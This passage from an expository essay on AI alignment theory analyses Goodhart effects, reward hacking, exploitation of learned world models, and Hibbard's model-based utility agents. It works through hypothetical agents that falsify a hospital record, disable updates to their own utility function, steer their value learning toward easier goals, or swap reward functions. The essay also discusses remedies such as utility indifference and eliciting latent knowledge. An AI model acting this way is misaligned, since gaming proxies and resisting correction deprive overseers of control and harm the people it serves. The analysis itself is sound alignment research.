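A fully Bayesian agent would make this correction automatically, because its value for a plan is an average over all the models it considers possible. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model, so its values don't reflect the chance that another model is right. The Bayesian agent's correction would still depend on its prior and on computing the averages exactly.

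People usually learn how noisy their estimates are by comparing earlier ones with what happened. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method that pools information from many experiments and varies the amount of shrinkage between them. An agent could do something similar with its predictions of observations. But matching errors don't appear in its history of predictions and outcomes, so it can't correct for them this way, and it would have no reason to shrink the value it assigns to falsifying John Smith's hospital record.

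### Common small errors and rare large ones

The figures so far assume normally distributed errors, which are almost never much larger than σ. Rare, very large errors are more dangerous to an agent that searches hard. Suppose plans' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares normal errors with errors that are zero for 999 plans in 1,000 and +10 for the remaining plan. Both kinds have a standard deviation of about 0.32. In both cases the agent picks at random among the plans whose computed value exceeds a threshold.

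| Threshold | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, rare error | Share of selected plans with the rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.01 | 1.89 | 43% |
| 4 | 3.86 | 0.13 | 97% |

With normal errors, a higher threshold always gives better plans. With the rare error, selection works slightly better at low thresholds but fails almost completely at high ones, because plans with a true value above 4 are much rarer than plans with the error. A designer who tested the agent only at thresholds of 1 and 2 would see no sign of this failure.

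Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. The computed value is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose X is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, V has a sufficiently lighter tail, and the two are independent. Then the average V of plans whose U exceeds a threshold approaches that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises without limit. If instead the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

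Their main subject is training language models on a reward learned from human ratings. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It gives little protection against heavy-tailed error. Suppose that, a fraction 1/t of the time, a trained model produces outputs with a reward above t, and otherwise behaves as before. These outputs add at least 1 to the average reward. If the original model produced them with probability p, the divergence is roughly (1/t) · log((1/t)/p). For t = 1,000, this is about 0.007 with a heavy tail, p = 1/t², and about 0.99 with an exponential tail, p = e^(−t). With the heavy tail, a tiny change in behaviour can therefore produce a large increase in reward, and that increase may be entirely error.

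Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two existing reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. They then searched directly for text with a high reward. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13, which was too small a gain to be the kind of exploit they feared. However, these tests measured the reward rather than its error, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed too.

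The reassuring half of the theory also assumes that errors are independent of true values, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption. A matching error can violate it too. For the agent that watches John Smith's record, the error is largest for falsifying the record, which is the plan with the lowest true value.

One recommended protection is to use bounded or light-tailed rewards. Hibbard's utilities already lie between 0 and 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But the rare error in the table is also bounded, and it still ruins the selection once the threshold is high enough.

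### When an imperfect utility function reverses a preference

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives an exact criterion for whether an imperfect utility function is safe however hard an agent optimises it. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite order. They are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

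Theorem 1 covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in probability. On such a set, any two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable. The theorem therefore covers the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state.

An agent with three actions shows why. Let the ideal utilities of the actions be 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the agent's utility function (the proxy) give them 1, 0.4 and 0. Both functions put the actions in the same order. But a policy can also mix actions:

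| Policy | Ideal utility | Proxy utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the middle action | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Takes the best action with probability 0.45, otherwise the worst | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The ideal utility function ranks the middle action above the gamble, and the proxy reverses that order. To avoid every reversal of this kind, the proxy would have to give the middle action exactly half the utility of the best one, which would make it equivalent to the ideal function. More generally, unless two functions always improve in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other.

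If the agent can use only the three pure policies, there is no reversal. Theorem 2 generalises this to finite sets of policies, where any reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition on how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of one point per policy, and the theorem fails if all the points lie on one line.

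Theorem 1 implies that a reversed pair exists, but not that the agent ends up with a bad policy. In the example, both functions rank the best action highest, so an agent free to take it does exactly what the designers want. The reversal matters if the best action succeeds only 45% of the time and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. The agent then gambles on it, although the designers would want the middle action.

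### The same result for models that predict wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines the same question for the world model, assuming the reward function is correct and known. A reversal here is a pair of policies where one is better in the real environment and the other is better in the learned model. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a learned model that does not rank all the policies correctly must reverse some pair, unless all the policies have equal value in the model or all have equal value in the real environment. This holds even if the set includes only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, so considering only competent agents does not rule out reversals.

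The proof has to differ from the one for rewards, because a policy's value changes in proportion to the rewards but not to the model's probabilities. Considering only a finite set of policies also helps less than it does for rewards. The conditions that guarantee a safe imperfect reward function don't guarantee a safe imperfect world model, and the paper leaves open which conditions would.

It does offer a guarantee against large reversals. Call a pair of models ε-exploitable if each prefers a different one of two policies by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models' probabilities for the next state never differ by more than δ in total variation distance, no such reversal can occur as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

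H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

This safe horizon follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. For ε = 1, it is 11 steps when δ = 0.01, about 33 when δ = 0.001, and 101 when δ = 0.0001. An agent with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 steps, so it needs a model whose probabilities are never off by more than about one in ten thousand to rule out reversals of more than 1.

The theorems cover finite environments in which the agent sees the full state, so they don't directly describe Hibbard's agent, which has to infer hidden states. They also treat reward errors and prediction errors separately, but an agent with a model-based utility function can make both.

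### A policy trained inside a learned game

The best-known demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario of the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Using these recordings, they trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and a second to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned game and tested it in the real one.

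In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the model this way. It could reach situations far from the recorded play, where the model was wrong. It also received the model's internal variables as input, which let it influence them unusually directly.

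They then varied a setting called temperature, which controls the amount of randomness in the model's predictions:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the first two rows had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game than in training. Its scores in the game averaged 1,092 but varied widely, with a spread of 556.

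*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent exploiting a flaw in its model. This is right about the vanishing fireballs, but the gap at a temperature of 0.10 has a different cause. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that with so little randomness, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the controller does. Almost any policy would get a nearly perfect score there, so the controller didn't need to find a trick, and the scores couldn't be used to identify better policies. The model was close to trivial in the sense used in the theorems. The row for a temperature of 1.00 is better evidence of exploitation, because policies did score differently in the model and the chosen one's score was still 277 steps too high, though some of that excess could also come from the model being too easy.

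### Errors of prediction in later systems

Training inside a learned model now works on much harder tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings and practised inside it. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone, and it did better than agents trained only to imitate the recordings. Practice in the model therefore helped more than it harmed, even if the policy exploited some of the model's errors. The comparison doesn't show how much the model overestimated the value of the agent's plans, because it only measures how well each agent plays.

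*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measures the overestimate as the return a planner predicted for each plan it carried out minus the return it then received. Depending on the planner, the average gap was 2.05 to 2.19 when the planners looked 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The paper finds no evidence that a planner finds the model's errors more efficiently when it follows the model's gradients as well as trying random variations. Most of the gap probably comes from the estimate of later rewards rather than from the search. The designers had fitted that estimate to the better outcomes in the data, which makes every planner optimistic.

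*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a small gap between predicted and actual returns for a simulated two-link arm that had to swing itself upright, tested over three training runs with ten episodes each. The paper attributes the small gap to planning only a short way ahead and making a new plan after every step. Each new plan starts from what the agent has just observed, so errors in the predicted state have little time to build up.

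However, a planner can also fail because its horizon is too short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests planners that have to reach a distant target. A planner that looked five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes. Success rose to 30% when it checked the outcome and replanned at every step, and to 36% when it instead looked thirty steps ahead without checking. The model's errors had more time to accumulate over thirty steps, but five steps were too few to show whether a plan led towards the target. The safe horizon limits the damage from a wrong model, but it may be too short for the agent's task.

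The gap can also be as large as the task allows. In three experiments with 100 episodes each, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* tested planners whose world models lacked one rule. In every episode, the planners got stuck at the boundary where the missing rule begins. They earned 17.7, 20.0 and 19.8 fewer units of return than a planner with the true rules, a loss of essentially everything available. In some settings they still scored better than random actions, but the paper attributes this to the shape of the reward.

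A similar error occurred with a real robot's model in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026). A humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, using a model learned from 16.5 hours of recorded play. In the model, the policy moved the hand straight into the lifting pose, and the box jumped into its grasp. After the researchers retrained the model on new real-world data, it no longer made this mistake. This repair worked because anyone could see that the real box had stayed on the table.

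A model can be fairly reliable at predicting the performance of policies that were not optimised against it. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a model's predicted success rates for a range of robot policies had a correlation of 0.88 with their real success rates, based on 20 real-world trials and 50 trials in the model per policy. This is encouraging for testing, but a policy trained inside the model would learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits.

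Even without any search, the model's errors may be optimistic. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares world models' predictions for 240 recorded action sequences with the true results in a physics simulator. The existing models often showed a robot completing a grasp that had failed, and they most clearly overestimated policies that rarely succeeded. Additional training reduced the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An optimistic bias of this kind inflates the values of bad plans more than those of good ones, so it can also change their ranking.

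*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examines three published families of world models on 26 Atari games and finds that errors in the predicted return are concentrated at the moments when the player earns a reward or the episode ends. It pairs each imagined episode with a real one that has the same starting point and actions. Replacing one imagined pair of frames at a time with the real pair shows how much each moment contributes to the error. A model may draw hundreds of frames well and still miss the one contact between ball and paddle that decides the score. Such an error would barely change average accuracy across frames, but a planner that looks for high returns could easily favor plans that contain it.

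### Errors in a learned reward

In most of these experiments, the researchers could compare the agent's return with a correct score from the environment. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies a planner whose score is itself learned from preferences between pieces of robot behaviour. The planner varies a sequence of actions and moves towards the versions that score well, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the best. A second planner uses the true reward instead, for comparison.

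Searching harder with the learned reward lowered the true return on every task except "window-open". With the true reward, harder search maintained or improved the return on every task except hopper, a simulated one-legged jumper. Apart from hopper, the losses therefore came from the learned reward, not the search itself. A reward learned from 300 human judgements failed fastest.

The planner failed in two ways. In one version of a drawer task, the learned score of the robot's behavior rose sharply while the true return fell, so the planner had apparently found states that the reward function overrates. In a plate-sliding task and in the runs with human judgements, both fell. Plans scored well when the planner selected them but fell short of those scores once it replanned, which the paper interprets as the optimizer's curse. A designer who watched only the learned score would notice this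 second kind of failure but mistake the first for success.

The planner started from a policy copied from demonstrations. On most tasks, random variations made that policy worse by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations of the true return, and picking the variations with the best learned scores recovered only part of this loss. On window-open, the exception, the variations lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0, so the search improved on the starting policy. An imperfect reward can therefore be useful if the alternatives are not much worse than the starting point and its scores distinguish between them.

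The paper concludes that a learned reward has to be tested on the plans the planner will propose, because it can do well on other data and still fail on those plans. That test requires knowing the plans' true return. But the designers of an agent with a model-based utility function can only compare the agent's predictions with what it later observes. That comparison would have exposed the box that jumped into the robot's hand, but not a matching error.

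## Updating the utility function as the model improves

Hibbard's remedy for an inaccurate utility function is to compute it again. As its history and computing power grow, the agent relearns its environment model and applies the designers' specification to the new one. Hibbard writes this with a utility function that has two arguments:

u(h_m, h) = proc(λ(h_m))(h)

Here h_m is the history from which the agent learned its model λ(h_m), and proc is the procedure that matches the specification to that model and returns a utility function. The second argument, h, is the history that this function scores. The agent judges every future by the same model until an update replaces h_m with a longer history.

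### Why an agent may resist an update

Maximizing expected utility won't lead the agent to choose such an update. Hibbard proves this for agents that choose, at each step, both an action and the policy they will follow from then on. Let π* be the policy that always picks the best such pair according to the current utility function. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ had a strictly higher value than keeping π*. This value is an average over the possible next observations, so π′ would have to do better than π* after at least one of them. But after that observation, π* again picks the best available pair, and the options include whatever π′ would pick, so π′ can't do better. The agent therefore keeps π*, and with it the current utility function. Hibbard cites Schmidhuber, who earlier reached a similar conclusion about agents that can rewrite their own code.

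Designers who want updates have to build them into the agent's definition, so that they happen whether or not the agent expects to gain. Hibbard's proof doesn't cover built-in updates, because it assumes that the agent chooses every change. But the same reasoning implies that the agent has a motive to remove them. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He compares it to maximising utility under a constraint, where the agent gains by removing the constraint.

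Take again the agent that has matched John Smith's health to his hospital record and, when he is ill, would rather falsify the record than treat him. An update is due before the agent has to decide, and it will match the goal to his body instead. The agent can do one of two things:

- Leave the update in place. Its later self will treat him, and the current utility function scores this at 0.90, the probability that the record will list him as healthy.
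- Disable the update. Its later self will falsify the record, and the current utility function scores this at 0.99.

The agent gains 0.09 by disabling the update, and the ideal utility falls from 0.90 to 0. Suppose the difference of 0.09 arises at every step, starting 50 steps from now. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 0.09 × 0.99⁵⁰ / 0.01 today, or about 5.4, so the agent would give up five steps of perfect utility to keep its mistaken utility function.

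An agent can make this calculation only if it foresees its own update. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, distinguish two ways for an agent to predict the results of a policy: it can allow for later changes to the policy, or it can assume that the policy will never change. Under the second assumption, the agent expects to falsify the record whether or not it disables the update, so it gains nothing by disabling it. Hibbard's value equations with h_m held fixed make this assumption, because they treat every future action as the best one by the present utility function. The conflict appears once the agent's model is good enough to predict the agent itself. An agent that ignores its updates avoids the conflict but plans badly. For example, it might spend twenty steps preparing to forge a record, only for an update to remove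 its wish to do so.

### Judging the future by tomorrow's values

A designer could instead have the agent score each future by the utility function it will have by then, so that it maximises u(h, h) rather than u(h_m, h). The agent then has no reason to protect its current utility function from change, but it can raise its score by influencing what it learns.

Suppose the agent's model includes John Smith's health only because he has regular medical examinations. If the examinations stop, the agent will relearn a model that contains only his record, because the record is then enough to predict everything the agent sees. The agent first decides whether to continue the examinations, then relearns its model, and then either treats him or falsifies the record, whichever scores higher under its new utility function.

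| Match in today's model | Plan | Score by today's model | Score by tomorrow's model | Ideal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Keep examinations, later treat him | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Record | Cancel examinations, later falsify | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Health | Keep examinations, later treat him | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Health | Cancel examinations, later falsify | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

An agent that judges outcomes by its current model protects its current match, whether or not that match is correct. If it judges them by its future model instead, it cancels the examinations in both cases, because doing so gives it the goal that is easiest to satisfy.

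Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses "motivated value selection" to mean an agent's manipulation of the process by which it acquires values. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should produce cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as one unit of utility if producing it is the right goal. The agent can first ask which goal is right, and it will believe the answer.

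If the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values, it won't ask. Not asking leads it to cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which it scores at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it scores at 1.5, for an average of 1. This is the same mistake as disabling the update.

If the agent uses the values that are correct in each possible world, asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has worked out in advance that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake and a utility of 1, while not asking still gives 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. If cakes were easier to produce, it would sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

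A Bayesian agent's current probability for a fact equals the average of the probabilities it may have after an observation, weighted by how likely each is. If it knew that the evidence would favour cake, it would already favour cake. Armstrong applies the same condition to values, so that no action can change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct.

Hibbard's agent breaks this rule because it keeps only the most probable model. Suppose the evidence makes model A 60% likely and model B 40%, and a test would either raise A to 80% or lower it to 40%, with equal chances. A's average probability after the test is still 60%, but running the test gives the agent a 50% chance of switching to B, whereas without it the agent would certainly keep using A to calculate its utility. If the goal is easier to reach according to B, the agent can gain by running the test even if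 the result is of no other use.

The rule also needs strengthening, as Armstrong shows with a variation. The agent can make three units of one product and one of the other, and it will learn which is which before it acts. Without asking about values, it makes three of whatever is easy and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it knows that the answer would be "the right goal is the hard one". After hearing that, it would make one unit of the right product and get 1, so it avoids asking. Yet asking leaves the expected probability of cake at 0.5, and the rule is satisfied. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact f:

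E[P(u is correct | f, a)] = P(u is correct | f)

An agent that meets this condition already believes, for each possible fact, what the answer would tell it, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

### Observing before acting

Hibbard's two-stage design is meant to get the model right before the agent can do harm. The first-stage agent only watches people and learns the most probable program given its observations. It would learn too little from a history without actions, so separate surrogate agents supply the actions. Each surrogate talks with one person and never with another surrogate, so that none of them learns how society works. After a period set by the designers, the first-stage agent reports its model, and a second-stage agent acts in the world with a utility function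 computed from that model.

Hibbard proves that the first-stage agent reports its model accurately. The agent scores each program q by P(h_m | q) · ρ(q) after the history h_m has ended, so nothing in the report can change that history. It also makes no predictions about what people will do with the report. This is a good way to keep a learner from influencing its own data, but it assumes that safe surrogates of about human level already exist, and it does not establish what the second-stage agent will do.

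Hibbard allows the second-stage agent to start once estimated errors fall below a threshold, but this test misses any error that predictions don't reveal. The agent can also pass the test under conditions that it will later change. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designers', given how the agent behaves. With the correct probabilities used earlier for John Smith, his record and his health disagree 15% of the time while the agent only watches, but 99% of the time once he is ill and the agent sets out to falsify the record.

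If the second-stage agent never updates its model, the model's initial errors remain. Hibbard wants the agent to relearn the model periodically, perhaps at every step, so the conflict returns in the second stage.

A similar difficulty arises because Hibbard's agent asks the people in its model to rate possible futures, and it could raise the ratings by altering those people. In his utility function u(h_m, h_x, h′), the agent learns its model from h_m, the people who do the rating live at the end of h_x, and they rate the world at the end of h′. Hibbard sets h_x equal to h_m to prevent the agent from altering the raters.

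For a similar reason, Hibbard keeps a fixed list of the people whose ratings count, so that the agent can't gain by creating people who are easy to please. He also assigns a rating of 0 to anyone who has died. If three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the simple average is 0.7. If the third person dies, removing them from the list would raise the average to 0.9, while counting their rating as 0 lowers it to 0.6.

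But values fixed at one time go out of date. Hibbard asks whether anyone today would want the world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he considers an outdated utility function a bigger risk than a changing one. So he has the agent move h_x forward as time passes. An agent that maximises the ratings of today's people would have a reason to prevent this, just as it may prevent updates to its model.

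### Learning from earlier updates

Hibbard later tried to make updating part of what the agent learns to maximise. The result is the self-modeling agent, which he describes in his book and, more briefly, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015). It doesn't look many steps ahead. It looks back over its history up to the present step t and gives each past action a(i) a value based on what followed:

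value of a(i) = [Σ from j = i to t of γ^(j−i) · u(h_(i−1), h_(i−1), h_j)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The denominator scales the finite sum to the size it would have if the history never ended. The agent then learns a program that predicts these values from its actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Hibbard designed it this way because an agent with limited computing power can't simulate what it would do with more. But it can learn from experience that more computing power led to higher values, much as one can predict a chess program's rating from the depth of its search.

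The formula scores each action with the utility function in force just before that action, so it scores later actions with more recent functions. Hibbard argues that the program therefore learns the updating procedure itself, and that the agent has no reason to remove it.

This argument seems incomplete. The function that scores a(i) also scores everything after it, including what the agent does after later updates. Suppose an agent whose goal refers to the hospital record once disabled an update and then kept falsifying the record. The formula would assign disabling the update an average utility of 0.99 per step, compared with 0.90 for leaving the update in place and treating patients afterwards. A program that learned from both cases would recommend disabling the next update. An agent without such experience might not discover this, but its inexperience is weak protection if it generalises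 well.

The changing utility function also brings back the incentive to alter people, since people who have become easier to please give later actions higher values. Hibbard counters it by comparing ratings of the same events. Let δ(n) be the value of everything that followed an action as rated by people at a later step n, minus its value as rated by people just before the action. A positive δ(n) suggests that the action made people easier to please. The agent then replaces the action's value with 0 if it breaks whichever of these conditions the designers have chosen:

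- Condition 1: δ(n) is never above 0.
- Condition 2: the sum of all the δ(n) is at most 0.
- Condition 3: the sum is at most 0 when the first δ(n) counts once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on.

Condition 3 detects an upward trend. If the differences at three successive steps are −0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, the action violates Condition 1. It satisfies Condition 2, because the sum is −0.10, but violates Condition 3, because the weighted sum is −0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.05.

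None of the conditions can separate an action's effects from what would have happened anyway. If people become more content for unrelated reasons, harmless actions get a value of 0. Curing someone's depression might also violate the conditions, although most people would approve of it, while making people harder to please satisfies them. The agent must then generalise from actions that got a value of 0 to manipulations it hasn't tried, and Hibbard says that success depends on how accurately it does this. He finds a proof hard to imagine and suggests estimating the probability of failure instead.

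He also lists four ways in which the self-modeling agent departs from the assumptions of his proof that an agent keeps its utility function:

| The proof assumes that the agent | The self-modeling agent | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|---|
| maximises expected utility | only approximates this, because its resources are limited | estimate its errors and wait until they are below a threshold |
| evaluates actions by applying its policy to future steps | learns the value of actions from the past | learned values have worked in practice, as in DeepMind's Atari-playing program |
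| meets the environment only through actions and observations | runs on hardware that the environment can alter | spend significant resources on defending it |
| never acts at random | may do so, to keep rivals from predicting it | it does so only when it estimates that this is best |

The replies make failure less likely but do not restore the proof. For example, Hibbard would not give the agent any action that directly rewrites its program. He accepts that no simple filter can catch indirect methods, such as building another machine to do the rewriting, so the agent must also have no motive to rewrite its program.

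### Compensating the agent for a change

Armstrong removes the motive by paying the agent exactly what it expects to lose. Suppose the agent maximises u until a signal tells it to switch to v. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

U = v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch is blocked)

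Once the agent has switched, the expectations are constants, so it maximises v. Before the switch, it expects the two terms in v to cancel, which leaves the value it would have expected from u without a switch.

In the hospital example, u refers to the record and v to John Smith's health. The agent expects 0.99 from u if it keeps its current goal and 0.90 from v if it switches. After a switch, its utility is v − 0.90 + 0.99, or v + 0.09. It expects 0.99 either way, so it has no reason to disable the update or bring it forward, and after the update it treats Smith.

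Armstrong proves that an agent of this kind maximises u before the switch, v afterwards, and gains nothing from blocking or encouraging the change. But before the switch it behaves as though no switch were coming. It would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain in u, so it might use up the medicine John Smith needs if that slightly improved his record. Armstrong accepts this drawback in exchange for indifference. He also mentions objections by Soares and colleagues that the agent may not preserve its updating machinery and may build other agents without it.

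The method fits Hibbard's updates less well than Armstrong's. Armstrong changes the goal and leaves the agent's beliefs alone, so the agent can compute both expectations from the same beliefs. When Hibbard's agent relearns its model, u is defined on the hidden states of the old model and v on those of the new one, and neither model may be able to compute both. The compensating term is then only an estimate. If the agent expects 0.90 from v but the formula subtracts 0.92, switching lowers its expected utility by 0.02, and it again has a small reason to prevent the switch.

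### Current reward functions and belief-based rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the reward function from changing the information it receives about the world. The delusion box changes the information, while disabling an update counts as changing the reward function because it stops the designers from correcting that function.

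The running example is a grid with three rocks and one diamond. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so an agent that leaves the reward function alone can earn at most 1. An agent that only maximises its reward signal could rewrite the function to count rocks instead, and earn 3. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores future states by the function it has now, so filling the goal area with rocks scores −3 and the agent gains nothing by rewriting the function.

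This resembles u(h_m, h) and has the same weakness. Suppose the designers actually wanted rocks and are about to correct the function. An agent that foresees the correction expects its later self to collect three rocks, which its present function scores at −3. If it blocks the correction, it can still get 1. If it plans as though its present policy would continue, it has no reason to block anything, but it also doesn't account for what its later self will do.

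A belief-based reward, which the agent computes from its beliefs about the world's state, addresses the second kind of tampering. Hibbard's model-based utility is such a reward. It can work because beliefs, when the agent updates them correctly, can't be expected to move in a chosen direction. For a utility that depends only on the hidden history z,

Σ over o of P(o | ha, q) · Σ over z of P(z | hao, q) · u(z) = Σ over z of P(z | ha, q) · u(z)

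The left side is the average utility the agent expects to compute after its next observation. The right side contains no observation, so the agent can raise this average only by acting on the hidden states, not by choosing what it observes.

Both sides of the equation use the same model q. If an observation can make the agent replace q with another model, the same situation may have a higher utility under the new model, and the equation no longer holds. Everitt and colleagues combine the remedies for the two kinds of tampering, but relearning makes the two kinds hard to separate, because observations are inputs to the utility function and also determine, through the learned model, what that function is.

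### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when an agent can influence the goal it learns. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 to a child with that goal, and being a doctor brings 1. The rule is always the same, but its effect depends on what the parents would say:

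| What the parents would answer | Expected reward if the child asks the mother | Expected reward if the child asks the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say banker or both say doctor, equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| Each answers banker or doctor independently, equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

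Learning is riggable if the agent's choices can change the goal it expects to end up with. A riggable process can lead the agent to choose an action that lowers its reward under every goal it is considering. For example, if visiting the mother lowered the reward by 0.5 whichever career was right, the child would still visit her to get 9.5 instead of 1.

Learning is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the right goal, and the agent's history only provides evidence about it. Let P(R | μ) be the probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ. The agent's probability for R after a complete history h must then be

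P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

When the parents always agree, their shared answer can be treated as the right goal, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. When they answer independently, there is no consistent way to assign a right goal to every environment. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child is certain of its goal after asking either parent, so banker and doctor would both have to be the right goal in the same environment. The child's choice of parent therefore determines its goal, although it doesn't change the odds of each goal.

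Unriggable learning that the agent can influence may still go badly wrong. For example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. It is meant to be rewarded for winning, but before the toss it can swap the reward functions for the two sides. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong found the same problem in his first rule for values, where the averages stayed the same while the connection between goals and facts changed.

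Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable. If the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is also equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one. They also present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

Hibbard's updates would meet their definition if the agent kept every candidate model and weighted the utility functions by the models' probabilities:

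u(h) = Σ over q of P(q | h) · proc(q)(h)

Each model q then has its own utility function, and the history affects only the probabilities. The conflict over updates also disappears, because the probability-weighted sum is a single utility function that already includes how the probabilities will change. Hibbard makes a related point about Dewey's proposal, in which an agent has a pool of utility functions and assigns them probabilities that depend on the history. He notes that their weighted sum is itself one utility function that never changes.

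No real agent could compute this sum, since it would have to match the specification to every candidate model. A real agent would use a few models and add others as its computing power grew. Each addition would again update the utility function, and the update may look like a loss when judged by the agent's current approximation.

Any mistake in the matching procedure would also affect the exact sum. If proc picked out John Smith's record rather than his health in every plausible model, the agent could not steer its learning towards an easier goal, but no evidence could make it pursue his health instead.

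## Reading what a learned model represents

A matching error doesn't show up in an agent's predictions, so the designers have to look for it inside the model. If they could work out what each hidden state represents, they could check whether the agent had matched John Smith's health to his body or to his hospital record, and correct the match before the agent acted on it.

### Two reporters for the same model

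In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to keep robbers out. Its core is a predictor, a learned model that takes recent camera video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks perfect even though the diamond is gone.

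The predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its internal state to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Hibbard's agent needs something similar, because its matching procedure must also turn hidden states into facts the designers care about.

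The difficulty is that training could produce at least two different reporters. Suppose the predictor and a person each model the world as a network of variables linked by probabilities. One reporter, the direct translator, computes the person's variables from the predictor's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

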